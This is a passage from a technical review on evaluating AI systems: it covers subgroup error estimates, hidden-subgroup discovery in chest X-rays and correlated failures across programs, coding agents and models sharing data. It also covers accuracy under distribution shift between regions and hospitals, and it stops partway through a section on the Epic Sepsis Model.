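The first sum penalises estimates that are far from the measured rates. Dividing by σ_a², the variance of Z_a, gives less weight to small groups, whose measured rates are noisier. The second sum penalises large adjustments, so the model departs from the shared constant only where the data justify it. If λ is zero, the method returns the measured rates unchanged, and if λ is very large, it gives every group the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value in between that best predicts data left out of the fit.

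To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rates. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the truth. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the ordinary estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. This gain is useful but modest. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a 20% narrower interval is equivalent to testing 47 people instead of 30.

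Two older and simpler methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, gave point estimates that were about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for them in this setting. Empirical Bayes moves each group's rate towards the overall mean, keeping a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ_a²) of the difference, where τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups. Suppose the true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a system fails four of the ten people in a small group. The fraction is about 0.22, so the estimate is 16.5% instead of 40%. For a group of 1,000 people with 400 failures, the estimate would be 39%.

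All these methods reduce noise but add some bias. If the true failure rate for the small group is 40%, the estimate of 16.5% hides a serious problem. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts beside the smoothed estimates.

A failure to find differences needs the same care. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates across groups. They attributed this to the small samples and warned against reading it as evidence that the model served everyone equally.

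Many companies buy the same speech recogniser or language model, and each may test it on its own customers. *SureMap* (2024) shows that pooling these tests can improve every company's subgroup estimates. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) combine similar smoothing with predictions that supplement scarce labelled data. They report more accurate estimates and intervals with close to the intended coverage, but their subgroups are types of task and conversation rather than groups of people.

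### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Evaluators can compare only the groups they have recorded, so they may miss a system's failures on a group that has no label. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such groups in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and first analysed its results in the usual way, by sex, age, race, type of X-ray and other recorded traits. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across these groups.

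They then used an algorithm to form the groups. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The algorithm sorted the X-rays into 15 clusters, so that those in each cluster had similar numbers and similar predictions from the cardiomegaly model. Across these clusters, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% for the recorded groups. In a cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts.

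An algorithm that searches for failing groups could easily find some by chance. To guard against this, Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of about 22,000 X-rays and measured performance on another, so if the model did badly on a cluster by chance in the first set, it probably would not do so again in the second. The algorithm also never used the correct diagnoses, so it could not simply group the model's errors together. When they compared each cluster with all the other X-rays, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Accuracy still differed significantly for 11 of the 15 clusters, compared with 8 of the 17 recorded groups.

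They also tested the algorithm on a problem with a known answer. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays, mostly those showing enlarged hearts, and trained a new model on the altered images. Without any information about the marks, the algorithm separated the four combinations of line and tag and revealed the performance gaps the marks caused. An analysis based on the lines alone missed much larger gaps. The marks were deliberately conspicuous, so the test does not show that the algorithm would find subtler causes.

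These checks make it unlikely that the differences are due to chance, but the comparison with recorded groups is less fair than it looks. Each recorded group was based on a single trait, whereas a cluster can reflect many. The algorithm also used the model's predictions to form the clusters. In the least accurate cluster, the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in nearly all the X-rays but only 61% showed one, so its accuracy was 61%. Grouping cases by predicted score tends to produce some clusters with very high sensitivity and others with very low sensitivity, even if the model works equally well for all kinds of patient.

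The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it, so it does not depend on the model's decision threshold. It differed significantly only for the least accurate cluster, and even that difference may be partly due to the narrow range of scores within the cluster.

The clusters also need interpretation. Many corresponded to the angle of the X-ray or to visible medical devices, and one contained many images with pacemakers. Others matched nothing in the records. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical data, the range of accuracy stayed similar but the clusters changed, and four were now linked to lung diseases. The clusters are best treated as leads for doctors to investigate, or as a reason to have a person check similar cases.

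### From one system to several

Clusters built from one system's predictions are a poor basis for comparing it with another, so an evaluation of several systems needs one set of groups for all of them. It also needs to test them on the same people. Let F₁ be 1 when the first system fails a person and 0 otherwise, and define F₂ in the same way for the second. The excess joint failure is then the covariance of F₁ and F₂. If G is the person's group, this covariance splits into two parts:

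Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | G)] + Cov(E[F₁ | G], E[F₂ | G]).

The first part is the excess within groups, averaged over the population. It is positive if the two systems tend to fail the same individuals within each group. The second part is the excess between groups, which is positive if both systems have higher error rates for the same groups. With two groups, it equals the product of both groups' population shares and both systems' error gaps between the groups.

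Suppose a bank has 800 callers who speak the majority dialect and 200 who speak a minority one, and is considering two pairs of speech recognisers. All four recognisers fail 5% of majority callers and 30% of minority callers, so a subgroup evaluation gives the same results for each.

| | Majority callers (800) | Minority callers (200) | All callers (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by any given product | 40 | 60 | 100 |
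| Failed by both products in the first pair | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Failed by both products in the second pair | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Each product has an overall error rate of 10%, so if failures were independent, both products in a pair would fail for 1% of callers. In the first pair, both fail for 2%, an excess of one percentage point that comes entirely from the difference in error rates between the groups (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.01). In the second pair, both fail for 8%, an excess of seven points. The difference between groups still accounts for one point, because the subgroup error rates are the same as in the first pair. The other six points come from the products failing for the same individuals within each group. As a result, neither product works for a quarter of minority callers with the second pair, compared with 9% with the first.

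The part within groups can also be negative. If two products with these error rates never failed the same caller, this part would be −2 points and the total excess would be −1 point.

Evaluators can calculate the part of the excess between groups from separate subgroup reports, even if each developer tested different people, provided that the groups and test conditions are comparable. To calculate the part within groups, they need a failure matrix. The split depends on how the groups are chosen. Dividing the minority callers by strength of accent, for example, could move some of the excess from within groups to between them. A large excess within groups is therefore a reason to look for an unrecorded trait, though poor phone lines or other difficult conditions could also cause it.

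Small samples are an even bigger problem here because joint failures are rarer than single ones. Suppose the bank tested one pair on 30 minority callers and both products failed the same three. The 95% interval for the joint failure rate would be 3.5% to 26%, which includes both 9% and 25%, so the bank could not tell which kind of pair it had.

### What developers publish

Many developers do not publish results by subgroup even for individual systems. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released general-purpose AI models. They found no evaluation of unequal performance across groups in 121 of the reports (65%). They also scored each report's detail on this topic from 0 to 3. Google's reports averaged 1.33, OpenAI's 1.18, Anthropic's 0.67 and xAI's 0. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed,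 not whether its tests were sound.

Across the seven social topics in the study, which also include privacy and environmental impact, developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison favours outside evaluations, because Reuel and colleagues found these by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report received a zero for every topic it left out. One developer said in an interview that companies often run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation.

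Medical products have similar gaps despite regulatory review. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which fewer than 4% gave information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, found none that gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) reported results by scanner manufacturer, including a system for finding lung nodules that detected 65% of them on one manufacturer's equipment and 69% on another's. None of the package inserts gave results by hospital, so a buyer could not see whether performance varied between hospitals.

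*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* reports that many public summaries of FDA-authorised devices emphasise subgroup performance, but that they may still not explain who must act when a device harms a group, or how the people affected can challenge a decision.

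## Controlled experiments with many versions of one system

A failure matrix can show that two systems fail the same people, but not why. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the systems, so they know what the systems share and can change it. The best-known early experiment tested whether programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

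In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program, a simple anti-missile system, read a set of radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

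All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Yet 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson started from each program's measured failure rate, pᵢ. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ), and the chance that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The chance that two or more fail is therefore P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. For n inputs and K observed joint failures, the test statistic is

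z = (K − nP) / √[nP(1 − P)],

which is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. Here nP is about 126 and the standard deviation about 11, so z is about 100. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. As Eckhardt and Lee had shown, uneven difficulty alone could produce such an excess.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half appeared in two or more of them. In a preliminary analysis, they found that students at both universities had made each of the shared faults, so a common teacher does not explain them. For example, some students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

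A shared mistake does not always cause joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake made each of their programs fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by the same researchers, reports that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs could also cause failures on the same input.

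The critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of writing several versions, and his former students. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' own six-program experiment had not tested independence. A NASA-led group had tested independence on 20 programs developed much like the critics' and had also rejected it.

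The programs were still more reliable together than alone. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated how often a majority vote would fail for every possible set of three student programs. The average was 37 failures per million inputs, compared with 698 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been only about one per million. Because no more than eight programs failed together, a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

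The size of the gain is hard to predict. In the NASA data, voting cut failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor faults the researchers simulated. The gain was smallest where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues therefore rejected the argument that several ordinary versions are always a better investment than one very good one.

### The same test with coding agents

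Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write, run and correct code. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, which made 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed immediately. (The paper says that 24 of the original student programs had failures, but Knight and Leveson's table lists 21.)

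Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29).

Nearly all of these joint failures come from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that covers the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), a circle of radius 2 covers all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 4.25.

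The published totals are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on another ten. The Rust programs had faults only in the two circle conditions, and they had exactly 419 joint failures. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. They found an ambiguity about how to measure angles, but choosing the wrong circle is a mistake in geometry.

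The observed count of joint failures is 3.7 times the expected count, compared with ten times for the students. One of the agents' programs failed on 10,469 inputs, which inflates the expected count, so the lower ratio does not mean that the agents' programs were more diverse. Without that program, there would still be 429 joint failures, compared with about 31 expected if the programs failed independently.

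Changing the language or the agent reduced identical failures only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 55% of those in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of those in the same language. The figures for different agents and the same agent were 55% and 65%. Ron and colleagues give no separate comparison for models. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed, but that is an advantage in accuracy rather than a benefit of combining agents, because someone who had known it in advance could have used one of those programs alone.

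Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. We can infer where the improvement came from using the pattern above.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs that 18 programs share | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting in sets of three almost eliminated the failures that only one or two programs had. It did little about the mistake that 37.5% of programs shared, because 31% of the possible sets contained at least two programs with that mistake. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left about 0.3 failures per million. A larger vote would have helped because fewer than half of the programs had the mistake, and a vote of all 48 would never have been wrong.

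### Overlapping failures and shared causes

One specification may happen to make a particular mistake unusually likely. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, therefore used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that were very easy or very hard for earlier models and discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests.

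For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of tests that both failed, O, with the number expected by chance. If the solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected overlap is F₁F₂/T, and the score is

Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))].

Suppose two solutions each fail three of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failed tests on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The score is 3 if they fail the same three tests and about −1.3 if they share no failures. Because the calculation accounts for how many tests each solution fails, two poor solutions do not get a high score just because both fail often.

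The average score was 2.04, and on average 66% of the pairs for a problem overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score was 3.39. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The baseline also treats all tests within each category as equally hard, so a high score could reflect either a shared weakness or difficult tests.

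Overlap scores cannot show whether two failures have the same cause, so Nogueira and colleagues also read the code of about 650 partly correct solutions to 15 problems. They chose the problems mainly for their especially high or low overlap scores. One low-scoring problem involved working out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. In a high-scoring problem, many solutions used a slow loop where a direct formula was available, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs.

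Low overlap between failures can therefore hide a common cause. But deciding what counts as one cause takes judgement, and "relying on totals" is a broad category. Whether failures share a cause also matters less to a user who needs one working program than to a developer deciding what to fix. If solutions with the same flaw fail on different inputs, one can still work where another fails.

Changing the model reduced overlap more than changing the language did, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated redundancy effectiveness, the improvement from voting divided by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among five solutions raised the average share of correct results from 88% to 91%. Its redundancy effectiveness was 0.44, so with independent failures the share would have risen to roughly 95%. When all five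 solutions came from the same model, effectiveness fell to 0.24.

The best pair of models scored 97%, no better than the 98% scored by GPT-OSS, the strongest single model. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the result illustrates a general problem with voting. Adding weaker systems to a strong one can lower accuracy more than the differences between their errors raise it.

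### Training on the same data

These code experiments did not control the models' training data. Bommasani and colleagues controlled it to test their component-sharing hypothesis that systems sharing components, such as training data or a pretrained model, will more often all fail the same people. They measured homogenization as the ratio described earlier, the observed rate of systemic failure divided by the independence baseline.

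They also calculate it for groups. If fᵢ is system i's overall failure rate and fᵢ(g) is its rate for group g, group homogenization is

Σ_g W(g) Πᵢ fᵢ(g) / Πᵢ fᵢ.

The weights W(g) can be based on how common each group is, equal for all groups, or zero for all but the worst-served group. Like any comparison of subgroup error rates, the group measure doesn't show whether two systems fail the same people within a group. If each system fails half of every group, the measure is 1 even if they fail entirely different people.

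The experiments on shared data used three datasets, in which the systems predict different things about the same person:

- US census survey records for 3.6 million people, with predictions of employment, income relative to the poverty line and health insurance.
- Records of 1,000 German credit contracts, with predictions of whether the loan was good or bad and whether the amount exceeded 2,000.
- Records of 21,790 US law students, with predictions of whether they would pass the bar exam and whether their law school grades would be above average.

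In one condition, the systems for all the tasks learned from the same n people. In the other, each system learned from a different random sample of n people from the same dataset. Every system had the same amount of data in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of sharing data. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the comparison with four types of model and a range of values of n, averaging 25 runs for each.

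Sharing the data generally increased homogenization but barely changed the systems' error rates, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect. The effect tended to be larger for small datasets, and in some comparisons it disappeared or reversed. Systemic failures are rare, so the outcomes of a few people can change the result.

Only the census data included race, in nine categories. Homogenization measured by racial group stayed close to 1 even when it was clearly higher for individuals. The systems failed the same people more often than chance would predict, but differences between racial groups explained little of this, so an evaluation by race alone would have missed most of the problem.

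### Sharing a pretrained model

A second set of experiments tested foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. Using photographs of celebrities, Bommasani and colleagues built one system to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They compared three ways of building the pair:

- training both from scratch;
- fine-tuning, which starts from the image model CLIP and adjusts all its parameters;
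- probing, which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output.

The systems trained from scratch showed the most homogenization, followed by the probed systems and then the fine-tuned ones. If sharing a model causes shared failures, probing should have produced the most and training from scratch the least. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the systems trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training data helped the others avoid.

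This result is consistent with the proof by Cohen and colleagues that sharing a backbone can only raise the chance of systemic failure. The proof compares one shared backbone with several chosen independently, whereas the experiment compared a shared backbone with none. Using CLIP also added a huge amount of training data, so the experiment changed both the sharing and the amount of data. A direct test would give each system its own, separately trained foundation model, which would be far more expensive.

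The language experiments adapted a single model, RoBERTa, to four tasks, including classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Probing again produced the most homogenization. A third method, BitFit, leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged but produced about as much homogenization as fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The number of shared parameters is therefore a poor guide to how often systems fail together. Because every system used RoBERTa, these experiments compare ways of adapting a model and do not show whether sharing one is harmful.

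### Later tests of the hypothesis

Gorbett and colleagues ran a similar test on small classifiers, called probes, that use a language model's internal activity to judge whether a statement is true. Training the probes on separate halves of the data, instead of the same data, lowered the correlation between their errors by only 0.043 for one type of probe and did not lower it for another. Halving the data also made the first type less accurate, so the effect of sharing data may be even smaller than 0.043. But only the probes' training data was split, and the 15 underlying language models may still have learned from much of the same text.

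In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained different types of model on the same data. When the models predicted Californian house prices, every pair had positively correlated errors, and similar types of model tended to have the strongest correlations. In an image test, the errors of convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model.

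This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because Li and colleagues did not include a comparison group trained on separate data in these tests. House prices also depend on factors missing from every model's inputs. If a district is more expensive than its recorded features suggest, every model will underestimate its price, even if the models learned from different data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing language models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or base architecture. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but those models also differ in many other ways.

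Bommasani and colleagues chose who was in each training set in their data-sharing experiments, so they could rule out such differences as an explanation. That control required simple tasks and models that took little compute to train hundreds of times. It also left few groups of users to compare. The groups were defined by race in the census data, and otherwise by hair colour, beards, or whether a text contained male or female words. None of the experiments compared users by language or region, so none tested whether sharing data harms speakers of a minority dialect more than it harms everyone else.

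## Experiments on distribution shift between regions and populations

Researchers test a system under distribution shift by training it on data from some regions, hospitals or countries and measuring its accuracy in others. The drop in accuracy shows how much worse the system serves people in the new place. Most of these experiments measure only the drop, but several give enough information to calculate limits on how often two systems would fail together.

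### Training in one place and testing in another

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets for such tests. In some, the test data come from places absent from training, such as a new hospital. In others, every group appears in training but some are rare, and the score is usually the accuracy for the worst-served group. Three of the datasets became standard tests of geographic shift:

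- Satellite photographs from five world regions, which a model sorts into 62 types of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Far fewer come from Africa than from the Americas.
- Satellite images from 23 countries, from which a model estimates household wealth. The test countries do not appear in training.
- Images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, in which a model looks for tumours. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently.

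A model may be less accurate in a new region because the task is harder there, rather than because of the distribution shift. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual plants harder to pick out even for a model trained there. To separate these causes, Koh and colleagues kept the test data fixed where they could and compared two models. They trained one only on data from the original places or years and the other on a mixture that included some data from the test setting, usually with about the same total number of examples.

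| Task | Score | Without data from the test setting | With some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Wealth | Correlation with surveys, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Finding wheat heads in new countries | Average accuracy | 49.6% | 63.3% |

In the land-use data, the gap between regions appeared only in the later images, so a subgroup evaluation on images from the training years would not have shown it.

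For the tissue slides, Koh and colleagues compared hospitals instead. Accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. The researchers chose all ten datasets because the shifts caused large drops in performance, and left out others with small drops, including one on recognising objects from self-driving cars in different locations. The results are therefore examples of how much harm a shift can do, and can't be used to estimate the typical harm.

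Recent studies still find a gap between hospitals on tissue slides. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training and reached 96.6% at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) reports 83.3% at unseen hospitals for a method designed to ignore differences in staining, only 1.6 points better than standard training in the same study.

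### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether, when one model loses accuracy in a new region, others lose as much. They trained many models on the same data, varying the type of model, its settings, the length of training and the number of examples. They then plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data.

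Before plotting, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, written z here, which is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where small improvements are hard to achieve. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line:

z(accuracy after the shift) = a · z(accuracy before) + b.

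For the land-use images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, later estimated its slope at 0.952 and its intercept at −0.163. A model with 60% accuracy on familiar images should therefore reach about 53% on the new ones, and a model with 70% about 63%. More training data of the same kind moved models along the line but not above it.

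A customer who switches to an equally accurate rival model should therefore expect about the same drop in accuracy. But the line describes only error rates, so it doesn't show whether the two models fail on the same images. Two models that are each 53% accurate after the shift could both fail on anywhere from 0% to 47% of images. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on about 22%.

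A change in the mix of easy and hard cases can produce such a line. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose every system is 40 percentage points less accurate on hard images than on easy ones, and hard images make up 20% of the familiar data but 40% of the new data. Every system's accuracy then falls by eight percentage points. If two systems are each right about 90% of easy images and 50% of hard ones, and their failures are independent within each kind, their joint failure rate rises from 5.8% to 10.6%. It rises because the new region has a larger share of hard cases, even though the systems are no more alike than before.

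### Similar models

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain these trends in a way that bears directly on joint failure. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each better model correctly classifies every image that a worse one does. Then all three models correctly classify 60% of the images, only the best two classify another 10% correctly, only the best classifies a further 10% correctly, and all three fail on the remaining 20%.

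A new dataset changes the sizes of these groups. If the two middle groups grow or shrink by similar factors, the differences between the models' accuracies change in proportion and the three points stay near a line. If one group grows fourfold and the other disappears, the three points no longer lie near a line. Mania and Sra prove that the models must lie near a line if they are ordered in this way and the shift is not too large, but neither condition is enough alone.

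In practice, a more accurate model gets right nearly all the images that a less accurate one does. Mania and Sra compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they measured how often the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong. The figure was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% failed independently, the figure would be 14%, and both would fail on 6% of images. If the figure is 5%, both fail on 15% of images, which is the better model's 20% error rate minus the 5% that the other model gets right.

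The same reasoning gives a limit on how much a backup can help after a shift. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set from new photographs, the relevant probabilities grew by a factor of at most 1.38, plus 0.8 percentage points. The 5% is the sum of two such probabilities, so it could rise to at most about 8.5%. If the better model's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, a typical drop on the new photographs, it would fail on 32% of the images. Both models would fail on at least 23.5% of the images, or nearly three quarters of the better model's errors.

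A new country is a bigger change than a rebuilt test set, and the limit could be much looser there. A straight line also does not prove that models are similar, because Mania and Sra's conditions are sufficient to produce one but may not be necessary. Mania and Sra leave open whether the similarity comes from the training data, the types of model or something else. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did better on the new photographs than the trend predicted, and Mania and Sra guess that this is because it was less similar to the other models. If so, a system trained on very different data may be a more useful backup, although several other models trained on large datasets did not beat the trend.

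### Estimating accuracy without labels

Checking whether a region follows the line normally requires labelled data from that region, which developers often lack. Baek and colleagues found a way to check using agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, which can be computed from the models' outputs alone.

When accuracy before and after a shift followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks usually followed one too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Their simpler method works as follows:

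1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled, familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the familiar data and on unlabelled data from the new region.
3. Apply the probit function to the agreement rates and fit a line.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each model's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new region.

For the land-use images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a model with 60% accuracy on familiar images, it would predict 55% accuracy on unfamiliar ones, close to the 53% that the accuracy line gives.

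A second version also uses how often each model agrees with the others in the new region. Let A₁ and A₂ be two models' familiar accuracies and G their agreement, and mark the values in the new region with a prime. If both lines have slope a and the same intercept, then

½[z(A₁′) + z(A₂′)] = z(G′) + a{½[z(A₁) + z(A₂)] − z(G)}.

Everything on the right side of the equation can be measured without new labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. With more models, the method finds the values that best fit all the equations. Its estimates for the land-use images were off by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9 points for treating agreement as accuracy.

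The method did worse on two other datasets from WILDS, the tissue slides and a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras in new locations. Its average errors were about 5.5 points on the slides and 5 on the photographs, where averaging the models' confidence scores did slightly better. In both cases, the poor fit of the agreement line was a sign that the method would be less reliable. The line accounted for only 23% of the variation on the tissue slides and 42% on the wildlife photographs, compared with at least 97% on the six datasets where accuracy followed a line closely.

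A good fit is still only an empirical regularity. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues do not claim that they are universal. Models that are more accurate before a shift are also not always more accurate after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that the models most accurate on familiar data do worst in the new setting.

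Agreement alone also cannot reveal a shared failure. In a yes/no task, the joint failure rate is

(agreement + p₁ + p₂ − 1) / 2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the new region. Two tumour detectors that agree on 80% of images fail together on 20% if each has a 30% error rate, but on none if each has a 10% error rate. A hospital could estimate the error rates from the agreement line, but a mistake of five points in both would shift the joint failure rate by five points as well.

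### Equal on familiar data, different elsewhere

On the tissue slides, a model's accuracy at the training hospitals poorly predicted its accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues found that models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to make models less sensitive to details such as colour, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

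Part of the variation may come from the test data. The dataset's 455,954 images are small patches cut from only 50 slides, and patches from the same slide look alike. A model that handles a slide's stain poorly can therefore fail on thousands of patches at once. In a simulation with other images, Miller and colleagues found that filling the test set with near-copies made accuracy after the shift much more variable.

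In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain how such differences can arise even between models built in the same way. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but rely on different features. Which of these models the developer gets depends on chance.

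D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in their random seed. Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a type of camera absent from training. The test on the new camera type used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the smaller sample is unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Ten versions of a system for diagnosing skin conditions also varied more in performance for some skin types than overall. For one skin type, the extra variation was probably more than noise (p = 0.03), but the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

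This is compatible with accuracy on the line because the two findings concern different comparisons. Miller and colleagues plotted models whose accuracy on familiar data varied widely, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. In such a group, only small departures from a line remain visible. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was at most half a percentage point. It was much larger for some artificial distortions, reaching 2.4 points for heavily pixelated images.

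Models that often give different answers can still share most of their failures. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned one large pretrained model 30 times with different seeds. The resulting versions averaged 52% accuracy on ObjectNet, and two of them gave different answers on 25.3% of images, compared with 6.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two versions must disagree whenever only one is right, so exactly one fails on at most 25.3% of ObjectNet images. Since each fails on 48%, both must fail on at least (48 + 48 − 25.3) / 2, or about 35%, compared with 23% if their failures were independent. When one version failed, the other therefore also failed at least 74% of the time.

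A backup detector seems more promising for the tissue slides. If one detector is 95% accurate at a new hospital and another is 50% accurate, both are wrong on at most 5% of images. They would also disagree on at least 45%, which would alert the hospital to a problem, but the hospital would need its own labelled slides to find out which detector to trust. Two detectors that are each 50% accurate could both be wrong on anywhere from none to half of the images.

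Koh and colleagues found less of this instability across WILDS as a whole. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.6 points with a shift and 2.0 without one. They suggest that training on several domains, and using data from yet another domain to choose models, may have helped.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals across the United States use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health records, developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

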